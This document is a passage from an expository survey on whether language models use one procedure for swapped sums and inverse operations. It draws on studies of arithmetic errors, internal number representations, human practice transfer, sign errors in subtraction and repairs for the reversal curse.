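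Matching wrong answers to a + b and b + a are stronger evidence of a shared procedure when the mistake is unusual. If a model makes error k with probability eₖ whenever it is wrong, two independent wrong answers match with probability Σ eₖ². With a hundred equally likely errors, they would match only 1% of the time, but real errors are much less varied. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined the mistakes of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on sums of numbers below 100. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If the same proportions hold for every sum, these two errors alone would make independent wrong answers match about 29% of the time (0.457² + 0.279²).

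Larger models make common errors too. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Close carries:** the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.
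- **Misalignment:** the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved a few places to the left or right.

Close carries weaken the evidence from matching errors. A column has the same total in both orders, since 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, so two entirely separate adders could make the same mistake in the same place. Bie and colleagues found that a simple rule often described these mistakes well: the model fails at each close carry independently with some probability e. With n close carries, it gets the sum right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If it fails in the same independent way each time it sees the sum, the probability that two wrong answers match is

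([e² + (1 − e)²]ⁿ − (1 − e)²ⁿ) / [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]²

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a ten-digit sum has two on average. With e = 0.05, two independent wrong answers to such a sum would match 48% of the time. For a 75-digit sum, which has about 15 close carries, they would match only 3% of the time. Getting the same wrong answer in both orders is therefore weak evidence of a shared procedure when the sum is short, but much better evidence when it is long.

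The 3% may be too low, because where a model fails may depend on the digits. According to *Close enough?* (2026), errors in ten-digit addition cluster where the "carry potential" is near a whole number and are rare elsewhere. The carry potential is roughly the amount that the columns to the right contribute before it is rounded down to a carry. In 37 + 58, the units contribute 15, or 1.5 tens, which is not close to a whole number. In 36 + 53, they contribute 0.9 tens, which is close to 1. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change these values. The 3% also calls for caution because Raju and Netrapalli found that a model of independent errors at each output token fit their data badly. They think that only a few wrong tokens are serious alternatives to the right one.

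Rarer errors would be better evidence of a shared procedure. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model misses a carry or adds an extra one, its internal state lies near the boundary between neighbouring digits, while other errors are scattered over more distant regions. If a + b and b + a produced the same scattered error, coincidence would be less plausible. Errors in multiplication can also match by chance. *Close enough?* reports that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, which usually leaves four possible wrong digits instead of nine.

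Sums of different numbers with the same column totals, such as 37 + 58 and 38 + 57, could serve as a control. If the model's wrong answers to 37 + 58 match those to 58 + 37 no more often than they match those to 38 + 57, the column totals are enough to explain the matches. The model could still have either one adder that works on columns or several with the same weakness.

Different wrong answers to a + b and b + a are poor evidence against a shared procedure, because one faulty procedure can produce both. When models in *AI-rithmetic* other than GPT-5 misaligned numbers, they nearly always treated the first number as if it had extra zeros at the end. Suppose a model uses the same procedure for both orders, and that procedure always appends one zero to the first number. It would compute 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, and 123,456 + 555,555 as 1,234,560 + 555,555 = 1,790,115.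 The correct answer to both is 679,011.

The result of a matching test would therefore depend on which mistakes a model tends to make. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, which can match by coincidence. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, which can differ even when the procedure is the same.

### What a symmetric method looks like

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it computes a + b and b + a the same way. Attention in a transformer runs from left to right, so the model computes the two orders differently unless training has produced weights that combine the numbers symmetrically.

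Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a method that would compute a + b and b + a the same way. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all represent a number partly as positions on several circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 2πa/T, so the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The representation also has a linear component that grows with the number, and together with the circles it forms a generalised helix. The models appear to add numbers by adding angles, as in the Clock method found in small networks.

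If the angles of a and b are α and β, the angle-addition formulas give the position of their sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Exchanging α and β changes only the order of multiplication in the first formula and swaps the two products in the second, so neither result changes. For 37 + 58 on the circle with period 10, the angles are 252° and 288°. In either order they add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of the digit 5.

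There is good evidence that the models use these circles. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the whole original state. The method also worked at the second number. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

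Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model performs the symmetric step using identities like the ones above, but they could not isolate this calculation. They describe the input to each important neuron as a combination of waves in a, in b and in a + b. Swapping the numbers leaves the waves in a + b unchanged, but it can still change the neuron's input because the waves in a and in b have separate strengths, which need not match. In GPT-J, neurons up to layer 18 depend mainly on the separate numbers and later ones depend mainly on the sum, so any difference between the orders should arise mostly in the earlier layers.

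A model could also use this method and still violate the rule, like the adder that misreads a final 8. Suppose it misreads the angle of a number x by δ(x) when x comes first and by ε(x) when x comes second. The angle of the sum is wrong by δ(a) + ε(b) for a + b and by δ(b) + ε(a) for b + a, and only one of these errors may be large enough to change the answer.

Models may also use other methods. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 98%, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms. They point to the heuristic neurons found in the closely related Llama3-8B, some of which look different from those in GPT-J. Earlier, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that feed-forward layers mainly use slow waves to estimate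 the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly handle remainders. A model could therefore treat a + b and b + a the same way in one part of the calculation and differently in another.

### Longer and shorter numbers in Gemma-2-2B

Sums of unequal length give direct evidence that a model treats the two orders differently. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 sums for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits, with two worked examples in each prompt. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first, and the gap grew as the numbers got longer. The exception was sums with a one-digit number, where accuracy changed less with length. Sun's later study of connections in the same model, described earlier, found the same advantage.

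To compare the mechanisms, Sun and colleagues patched one attention head at a time between sums with numbers of the same lengths. For sums with a one-digit number, the important heads differed with the order. When the longer number came first, heads in layers 5 and 14 stood out. When it came second, many more heads mattered. Some middle-layer heads were important in only one of the two orders.

Some of this difference is likely even with a shared adder, because swapping numbers of unequal length changes how far their units digits are from the equals sign. Gemma-2 models split numbers into single digits. In "1234 + 5 =", the units digits 4 and 5 are three tokens and one token before the equals sign. In "5 + 1234 =", the 5 is six tokens before it and the 4 is one token before it. In "37 + 58 =" and "58 + 37 =", the units digits are four tokens and one token before the equals sign in both orders.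 The result for unequal numbers is therefore weak evidence about pairs of equal length, which make up much of the test set used by Yan and colleagues.

The study also compared only attention heads, because Sun and colleagues assumed that attention carries out algorithms and feed-forward layers mainly retrieve knowledge. The work on GPT-J and Llama3-8B found that feed-forward layers do most of the arithmetic. The comparison may therefore have covered how the model finds the numbers but missed how it adds them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the circuits for longer sums all use the circuit for adding two single digits. If so, both orders would share that part, but the overlap in important heads that they found is too little evidence to establish this.

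Sun draws a stronger conclusion from the later study: the model "does not respect commutativity" (the rule that a + b = b + a). The difference in accuracy supports this as a claim about the model's behaviour, but not yet as a claim about how it computes the sum.

### Learning that order does not matter

Training can produce a network that treats different orders of the same numbers alike. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 network from random weights to add six numbers modulo 7, 11 or 13, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. For each sum used to test the effect of order, the training data contained the six numbers in only one order, and the network had to add them in other orders.

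The network eventually answered more than 99% of these questions correctly, but it needed between 10,000 and 20,000 training examples of the rule for each operation. It needed only about 1,000 examples to learn that adding zero changes nothing. In one run on the 7-hour clock with 3,000 examples of each kind, it answered every training question correctly but still did poorly when those questions were put in a new order.

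Chang and colleagues also included an invented operation that gave each set of six numbers a random result, which stayed the same whatever order the numbers were in. The network learned the rule for this operation as easily as for addition. It could not have calculated the results, so it must have learned to recognise the same numbers in a new order. On the 7-hour clock, there are 46,656 ordered sequences of six non-zero numbers but only 462 unordered sets. A network could therefore store one answer per set, much like the lookup table that puts the smaller number first.

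A network could pass this test by ignoring the positions of all symbols. To prevent that, the researchers trained it at the same time on operations where order matters, including one that always returns the first number and one that returns the last. It learned these too, so it must have ignored order only for operations where order doesn't matter. The researchers also proved that suitable attention weights can make the final state identical for every order of a sum. The trained network's states for different orders of a sum were not necessarily identical, but with more training data they became more alike than its states for different orders under the other operations.

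These results show that a transformer can learn to treat a + b and b + a alike, but may need many examples to do so. They don't show whether large language models have learned this, because the network in this experiment was small and ordinary text contains a very different mixture of sums.

### When ignoring order is the mistake

A model that ignores order can also get the wrong answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests chains of additions and subtractions such as m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22. A model can find b without working out m or z by combining the numbers with their signs: 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. If the middle step is z = 11 − m instead, the right answer is still 22, but the same shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. The shortcut fails because m is now being subtracted, and subtraction depends on order.

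The researchers trained small GPT-2 networks on such problems, using a 23-hour clock to keep the numbers small. A network that always saw the steps in the order of calculation learned to work through them one at a time. It solved 99% of problems with one step more than any in its training data. A network that saw the steps in shuffled order did much worse, and its accuracy on five-step problems depended on how many steps subtracted a variable:

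| Order of steps in the question | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Reverse | 90% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Random | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The columns after the first show that the network was probably just combining the numbers. The first column alone would not reveal this, because when no step subtracted a variable, the network did almost equally well whichever order the steps came in, as one would expect if it understood the problem. The accuracy of the network that worked step by step hardly changed as the number of these subtractions rose, so subtracting a variable is not in itself too hard for such a network.

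Large models showed a similar drop when they had to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable, whatever order the steps came in. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions. The only evidence for these models is their accuracy, and keeping track of the signs may simply be harder for them. Still, the work of Lin and colleagues is a good reason to test subtraction whenever a model passes a test with swapped sums. A model that gives the same answer to 58 − 37 and 37 − 58 is ignoring order, and its consistent answers to 58 + 37 and 37 + 58 may have the same cause.

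### An experiment that would decide the matter

A researcher could test whether the two orders share a procedure by moving an intermediate result from one order to the other and checking whether the model uses it. The carry is a good choice because it affects the answer without containing it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of transfer between two versions of a model. Its experiments copy internal states between matched problems with opposite carries, then subtract the effect of copying a state from the same problem to account for any disruption caused by the copying itself. The same method could be used to move states between the two orders of a sum.

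Take a model that writes its answer digit by digit and is about to answer 37 + 58. Its first digit should be 9, because 3 + 5 = 8 and the units carry 1. The researcher copies part of its internal state from a run on another sum (the donor), chosen so that three outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| Donor | Carry from units | First digit of donor's answer | First digit for 37 + 58 if only the carry moves |
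|---|---|---|---|
| 37 + 21 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 21 + 37 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 37 + 24 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 24 + 37 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

An answer that begins with 8 would mean that the model combined the donor's missing carry with its own 3 and 5. If it had copied the donor's answer, the first digit would be 5. The researcher would first use the donors that begin with 37 to find a place in the model where moving the state has this effect. The decisive step is to copy from the same place in the runs where 37 comes second. Let m be the log probability of 8 minus the log probability of 9 after copying. The result is then

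transfer = [m(21 + 37) − m(24 + 37)] / [m(37 + 21) − m(37 + 24)]

A value near 1 across many sums, and in both directions, would mean that the later part of the model uses a carry from either order in the same way. A value near 0 would suggest that the model represents the carry differently in the two orders. The test should use the final position, where information about both numbers is available, so that a difference in where the model finds the digits is not mistaken for a difference in how it adds them. If the two orders share a procedure, switching off the components that supply the carry in one order should impair performance equally in both, and more than it does on sums without carries.

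The most useful pairs would be sums that a model always gets right in one order and always wrong in the other. Suppose it answers 95 to 58 + 37 but 85 to 37 + 58. Copying the carry from 24 + 37 into 37 + 58 should then change the 8 to a 9, even though the answer to 24 + 37 begins with 6. If it does, the part of the model that uses the carry works in both orders, and the mistake happens earlier. If it doesn't, but the same copying works between sums that the model gets right, the mistake happens in a later step that the two orders may not share.

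## Whether inverse operations draw on the same knowledge

An inverse question, unlike a sum with its terms swapped, can require a new method. A system that can answer 7 × 8 may still be unable to answer 56 ÷ 8. There are at least three ways to do the division, and they differ in their use of the multiplication fact.

### Three ways to divide

A system may store 56 ÷ 8 = 7 as a separate fact from 7 × 8 = 56. It can then know either one without the other, and its wrong answers should often be answers to similar questions. Rickard (1998), in *Representation in Skilled Mental Arithmetic*, notes that when college students multiply under time pressure, 70–90% of their errors are typically answers to problems that share a number with the one asked, such as answering 4 × 7 with 21, which is 3 × 7. A similar error in division would be answering 56 ÷ 8 with 6, which is 48 ÷ 8.

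A system can also solve 56 ÷ 8 by searching its multiplication facts for the number that gives 56 when multiplied by 8. Mistakes in multiplication then carry over to division, so a system that has stored the wrong answer to 7 × 8 should fail on both 56 ÷ 8 and 56 ÷ 7. The search can also go wrong even when every stored fact is right.

The third way is to use an algorithm. Repeated subtraction takes 8 away from 56 until nothing is left and counts the steps, so miscounting by one gives 6 or 8. Long division handles larger numbers. It starts from the left, while written addition and multiplication start from the right, so an early mistake affects the digits that follow. To divide 3,472 by 8, a student first divides 34 by 8, which gives 4 with 2 left over. If the student writes down 1 left over instead, the answer comes out as 421 rather than 434. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs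 in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) points out the reversed order and reports that an ordinary transformer divides poorly when both numbers have several digits.

Failure on an inverse pair is therefore weaker evidence against a shared procedure than failure on a swapped pair. A model that gets 7 × 8 right and 56 ÷ 8 wrong may use the same stored fact for both and fail only in the search. Division may also be harder. If a model answers 90% of multiplications and 60% of divisions correctly, at least 30% of its inverse pairs must be violations, whatever the mechanism. Success on both questions is also only weak evidence for a shared procedure, because separate facts or a division algorithm would give the right answers too.

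### Practice transfer in people

An adult who knows 7 × 8 can usually work out 56 ÷ 8, but the two answers may come from different memories. Adults make few mistakes on such questions, so psychologists measure how quickly they answer. If practice on one question also speeds up answers to another, an effect called practice transfer, the practice has probably strengthened something that both questions use.

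The identical elements model, which Timothy Rickard, Alice Healy and Lyle Bourne proposed in 1994, predicts when transfer should occur. It assumes that skilled adults store one fact for each combination of two given numbers and a required operation. 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 use the same fact, because order does not matter in multiplication. But 28 ÷ 4 and 28 ÷ 7 each have their own fact, so 4, 7 and 28 require three facts in all. The required operation is the one that produces the answer, whatever sign appears in the question, so "4 × _ = 28" counts as division.

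Rickard and Bourne (1996), in *Some Tests of an Identical Elements Model of Basic Arithmetic Skills*, gave 24 psychology students 16 problems each, half multiplication and half division written with a multiplication sign. The students practised each problem 90 times over three sessions. They then answered the same problems, altered versions of them, and problems they had not practised in any form. The table shows how practice affected their speed on two example questions, compared with unpractised problems.

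| Practised question | Effect on 4 × 7 = _ | Effect on 4 × _ = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 7 = _ | Large benefit | No detectable benefit |
| 7 × 4 = _ | Almost as large | No detectable benefit |
| 4 × _ = 28 | No detectable benefit | Large benefit |
| 7 × _ = 28 | No detectable benefit | No detectable benefit |

Rickard and Bourne compared conditions using the F statistic, which is close to 1 when a difference is no larger than chance variation would produce. For multiplication speed, F was 373.7 when they compared the two conditions that showed a benefit with the other three, and below 1.12 in their comparisons among those three, which included the unpractised problems. For division, F was 253.6 when they compared the practised questions with all the others. One comparison among those other questions came close to significance (p = 0.067).

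In a similar experiment in 1994, changing the operation slowed students by about 350 milliseconds on multiplication and about 400 milliseconds on division, and roughly tripled their errors. They were still faster on the changed problems than they had been at the start, but without unpractised problems for comparison, it was unclear whether this came from some transfer between operations or just from practice with the keypad. The 1996 experiment added unpractised problems to distinguish the two, though a sample of 24 students could still miss a small amount of transfer.

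Reversing the order of a multiplication also slowed the students a little, by about 80 milliseconds in the 1994 experiment. If both orders use the same fact, this delay should come from reading the less familiar version. Rickard and Bourne had another 24 students practise some multiplications in digits and others in words, then tested them in both formats. On questions in words, the practised order was reliably faster than the reverse order if the students had practised it in words (F = 27.1), but not if they had practised it in digits (F = 0.85). Rickard and Bourne conclude that practice on 4 × 7 transfers completely to 7 × 4 after accounting for familiarity with the written form.

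They add that children often store the two orders separately at first, so the shared fact seems to develop with experience. The small networks that Chang and colleagues trained also had to learn that order does not matter in addition.

The division errors in the first experiment suggest that practice had created direct links from a product to an answer. A student who had practised 4 × _ = 24, for instance, might answer 6 to another division of 24. Of 116 errors on questions where this could happen, 57 (49%) were the practised answer, compared with the 14% expected if all seven wrong answers were equally likely. Some of these errors may have come from repeating a number in the question, as in answering 6 to 6 × _ = 24, but only 23% of errors were repeats on questions where the practised answer could not interfere. Outside the laboratory, people divide 24 by several different numbers, so the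 strong link between 24 and one answer may be partly due to the training.

### Transfer between operations

Later experiments found more transfer than the original model predicts. Jamie Campbell, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, reported in 1999 that answering a multiplication such as 7 × 9 helped people answer a difficult division such as 63 ÷ 7 a few questions later. Answering 63 ÷ 9 first also helped. Campbell suggested that people sometimes solve a division by recalling a related problem. Practice on 7 × 9 could then speed up 63 ÷ 7 even if the two facts are stored separately.

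Campbell's group tested this explanation in 2006 by asking 56 volunteers after each question whether they had remembered the answer or used a strategy. The table shows how many milliseconds faster they responded when they had recently answered the same question or its inverse.

| Question | Answers included | After the same question | After its inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | All | 118 | 41 |
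| Division | All | 172 | 41 |
| Multiplication | Remembered only | 88 | 20 |
| Division | Remembered only | 127 | 7 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. Most of the transfer between operations therefore came from questions that people worked out. It also came mainly from questions with larger numbers, where a multiplication sped up the inverse division by 83 milliseconds and a division sped up the inverse multiplication by 64. These results support Campbell's explanation, although people may not always notice how they reached an answer.

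In the same year, the group extended the test to addition and subtraction with 48 other volunteers. On average across many problems, answering a sum such as 9 + 6 sped up 6 + 9 by 55 milliseconds, about as much as repeating the same sum did (54). Repeating a subtraction such as 15 − 6 sped it up by 107 milliseconds, while answering 15 − 9 first sped it up by only 44. Neither addition nor subtraction became reliably faster after its inverse. These results are close to what the identical elements model predicts, except for the transfer between the two subtractions.

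More recent experiments suggest that inverse operations do draw on the same knowledge. De Brauwer and Fias (2011), in *The Representation of Multiplication and Division Facts in Memory*, found that practicing a division problem sped up the matching multiplication problem, and vice versa, even for small problems that people solve from memory. They conclude that the two operations share memory representations. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Campbell and Agnew in which practice on 3 + 2 sped up 5 − 2, which conflicts with the 2006 result for addition and subtraction.

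An earlier study of children also fits the idea of connected memories. De Brauwer and Fias (2009), in *A Longitudinal Study of Children's Performance on Simple Multiplication and Division Problems*, tested eight-year-olds twice a year for two school years. Every effect they found in multiplication, such as the effect of larger numbers, also appeared in division. This is weaker evidence than practice transfer is, because two separate sets of facts could develop in parallel if children learned them in a similar order.

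Rickard revised the identical elements model in 2005 to allow for some of this. In the revised version, a multiplication fact also contains a link from the product back to its factors, such as from 56 to 7 and 8. People can use this link to divide when they do not remember the division fact. A person may therefore store 56 ÷ 8 as a separate fact and also be able to work it out from 7 × 8.

### Separate facts and a known rule

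How people store inverse facts remains disputed, but the 2006 results show why storing them separately does not mean that people don't know the rule. Practice on one operation did not reliably transfer to the other when the volunteers remembered the answers, but it did when they used strategies, which suggests that they could use the relationship between multiplication and division when they needed it. Someone who knows that the operations undo each other may still remember 56 ÷ 8 = 7 separately because recalling it is quicker than working it out.

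However, a person who can do both operations may not use the rule. Dubé and McEwen (2009), in *A microgenetic study of the multiplication and division inversion concept*, gave sixth-grade pupils problems of the form d × e ÷ e over several weeks. A pupil who notices that multiplying and dividing by the same number cancel out can answer d without calculating. Over a third of the pupils never discovered this shortcut, despite years of arithmetic lessons.

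A language model that answers 7 × 8 correctly and 56 ÷ 8 wrongly may lack the division fact but still be able to use the inverse relationship when the multiplication is in its prompt. Similarly, some models fail to reverse facts they learned in training but easily reverse facts given in the prompt.

### Subtraction and the missing minus sign

Subtraction is the inverse of addition, but swapping its numbers changes the sign of the answer, so 58 − 37 is 21 and 37 − 58 is −21. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). Nearly all subtracted well when the first number was larger, and several were almost perfect. When the answer was negative, five of the eight scored below 5%.

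The table shows accuracy on questions with negative answers. "Size only" counts an answer as correct if the number is right, even without the minus sign. The last column shows results for the instruction-tuned version of each model, prompted without examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, size only | Five examples | Five examples, size only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
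| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 5.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 90.7% | 100.0% |

The Gemma and Qwen models failed on questions as simple as 3 − 7. The researchers tested them on 45 single-digit problems with negative answers, each worded five ways, and found the same trend with longer numbers. The pattern also held when the question was rewritten as −7 + 3, so the difficulty comes with the negative answer and not with one way of writing subtraction.

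Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right size but omit the sign. Without examples in the prompt, this describes the two OLMo models well, but five of the other six got even the size right less than half the time. With five solved examples, all eight models got the size right 88% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently compute the difference. Producing the sign was a separate problem, since Gemma-2-9B, given the same prompts, gave the right number 95.6% of the time but never included the minus sign.

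A model that answers 4 to 3 − 7 may work out that the answer is negative but fail to write the sign, or it may always subtract the smaller number from the larger, as some children do. To tell which, Jobanputra and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sign of the answer from the final layer of three models. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the models represent the sign but do not write it.

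That evidence is weaker than it looks. If the final layer still contains the sizes of both numbers, a classifier can learn to compare them even if the model never does. A high score is also easier to reach because single-digit subtraction has only 90 problems in which the two numbers differ. A stronger test would change the part of the model's state that the classifier reads and check whether a minus sign appears or disappears in the answer.

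Instruction tuning removed most of the failures, which shows that they were not a fixed limit of these models. It is still unclear whether the pretrained models already encoded the sign, because the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained ones, and so could compute the answer in steps. The tuning may also have taught the models to handle negative answers, since Jobanputra and colleagues found subtractions with negative answers in the data used to tune the OLMo models.

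The gap between addition and subtraction in this study provides little evidence about inverse pairs. Inverting a sum of two positive numbers always gives a subtraction with a positive answer. For example, the inverses of 37 + 58 = 95 are 95 − 58 and 95 − 37. The models did well on subtractions with positive answers, but that success could come from shared or separate knowledge.

Evidence from inside the models has not settled the question either. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports structurally similar results for addition and subtraction, but two separate mechanisms can have a similar structure. The neurons that Llama3-8B uses for different operations overlap heavily, as described earlier, but this does not show that a stored sum helps with the inverse subtraction.

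### A paired test for language models

No published experiment appears to test a language model on multiplication facts and their inverse divisions as pairs, or to train it on one and test it on the other. Some studies leave out the inverse operations. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), for example, omits subtraction because it resembles addition, and division because it introduces decimals.

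Other studies cover several operations but do not compare matching facts. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model on written steps for all four basic operations. It learned to follow the steps first and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through them. It mastered division after multiplication, but this order does not show whether multiplication facts helped, because division may have been harder.

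*MRKL Systems* (2022) reports on models trained on one operation and tested on the others. Training on addition worked almost perfectly for subtraction and multiplication, while training on other operations transferred poorly to division. But these models passed each problem to a calculator, so the experiment measured whether they could read the question and identify the operation, not whether they could use 7 × 8 to find 56 ÷ 8.

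A paired test could begin by asking a model 7 × 8, 8 × 7, 56 ÷ 7 and 56 ÷ 8, and the equivalent four questions for many other facts, without letting it write out steps. The expected number of violations is calculated as it was for swapped sums, except that the two accuracies can differ. If the model gets 90% of multiplications and 60% of divisions right, independently of each other, 42% of the pairs should be violations (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1). The calculation should again use groups of equally difficult facts.

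Training gives a better test because the researcher can control which facts the model practises. The facts should be ones the model usually gets wrong in both directions, such as 67 × 83 = 5,561. The researcher would randomly divide 1,500 such facts into three groups of 500. The model would practise one group only as multiplications, another only as divisions, and the third not at all. Mixing both kinds of practice in one training run reduces the risk that the model forgets how to answer one kind of question, as Qwen2.5-7B did when Yan and colleagues trained it only on letters.

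After training, let M be the model's accuracy on divisions whose multiplications it practised, D its accuracy on divisions it practised directly, and N its accuracy on divisions from the unpractised group. Then

transfer = (M − N) / (D − N)

A value of 0 means practising a multiplication gave no special help with the inverse division, and a value of 1 means it helped as much as practising the division itself. If M is 50%, D is 90% and N is 30%, the transfer is one third.

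The unpractised group provides a chance baseline that accounts for lucky guesses and any general improvement in division. With 500 facts per group and an accuracy of about 30%, chance alone would often make M and N differ by 3 percentage points, but rarely by more than 6. Facts that share a number are not fully independent, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with new random groups to check that the difference persists.

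Improvement on the unpractised group (a rise in N) would suggest that training had improved a general method in the model and not just individual facts. Campbell and Chen point out in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* that practising a procedure often makes people faster on questions they have not practised. For instance, people who practise B + 3 by counting through the alphabet also get faster at B + 2. Campbell and Chen looked for the same effect in simple sums, such as from 4 + 3 to 4 + 2, and found none, which counts against the idea that skilled adults solve them by fast counting. To learn whether multiplication practice caused a rise in N, the researcher would need another run without the division practice.

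High transfer would show that the model uses something it learned from a multiplication when it divides, but it would not show whether the model searches its multiplication facts or uses a two-way link. Low transfer would suggest separate storage, but the model might still know the rule. The training-direction explanation of the reversal curse also predicts low transfer.

The researcher could test whether the model can use the inverse relationship by putting two multiplications in the prompt, such as 67 × 83 = 5,561 and 67 × 79 = 5,293, and asking for 5,561 ÷ 67. The model would have to find the matching product and choose 83 over 79. If it does this reliably, it can use the relationship, even if training on a multiplication does not help it do the corresponding division.

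## Whether repairing reversal stores a fact once or twice

Several training methods let a language model answer reverse questions about facts it would otherwise know in only one direction. A model repaired this way may store such a fact once, in a form that serves both questions, or twice, with one entry leading from A to B and another from B to A. Both arrangements give correct answers, but if the fact changes, a model that stores it twice needs both entries corrected instead of just one.

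### Training on reversed text and hidden words

The most direct repair is to train the model in the missing direction as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. Reversing "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" while keeping each name intact gives "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne", which trains the model to predict the composer after the work.

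In a test with invented symbols as names, ordinary training produced no correct reverse answers. Training with the text reversed word by word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the reversed text also had the names backwards. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact gave 100% at every length. Cutting the text into random pieces and reversing their order also works. It raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on reverse questions about invented celebrities from 0% to 99% for facts stated name first, and from 4% to 70% for facts stated description first.

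One test used invented biographies. Given a person's details, a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact produced the full name 99% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on text reversed word by word produced the full name 0% of the time and the surname 99.3% of the time. Each model could produce whichever part of the name came next in its reversed training text. Reversal training therefore seems to add an extra link from a cue to a particular word rather than a record of the person that the model can use freely. Facts learned from ordinary forward text have a similar limit, though, because models often cannot give the end of a name without writing its beginning first.

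Other repairs change what the model learns to predict. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a model that can train either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. When GLM trained on the same name-first facts with each objective, the choice of objective determined whether it could answer reverse questions. The two-billion-parameter version answered 88% of them correctly after training to fill in blanks and none after training to predict the next token. The ten-billion-parameter version answered 74% and none.

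### What a masked diffusion model shares

Masked diffusion models use the same idea throughout training. Training hides a random share of the words in each text, and the model predicts them from the words that remain on either side. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

Jeon and colleagues trained two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and three ordinary models to name the child of a given parent, then asked them to name the parent of a given child. LLaDA answered 48.3% of these reverse questions correctly and Dream 50.0%, compared with 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0% for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

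Hiding A in "A is B" makes the model predict A from B, but this does not fully explain the advantage. In training the model sees "[blank] is B", with the blank before B, while the reverse question "B is [blank]" puts it after B. Jeon and colleagues analysed a network with one attention layer to find out how practice on the first could help with the second. In this network, a visible word B adds to the score of the answer A by

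α · Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is a combination of weights that measures how strongly B supports the answer A, and α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B. In most modern models, position affects where attention goes but not the content it carries, so Y(A, B) is the same in both word orders. Training on "[blank] is B" increases Y(A, B), and the model can use the same value to answer the reverse question if enough attention still goes to B. Jeon and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average.

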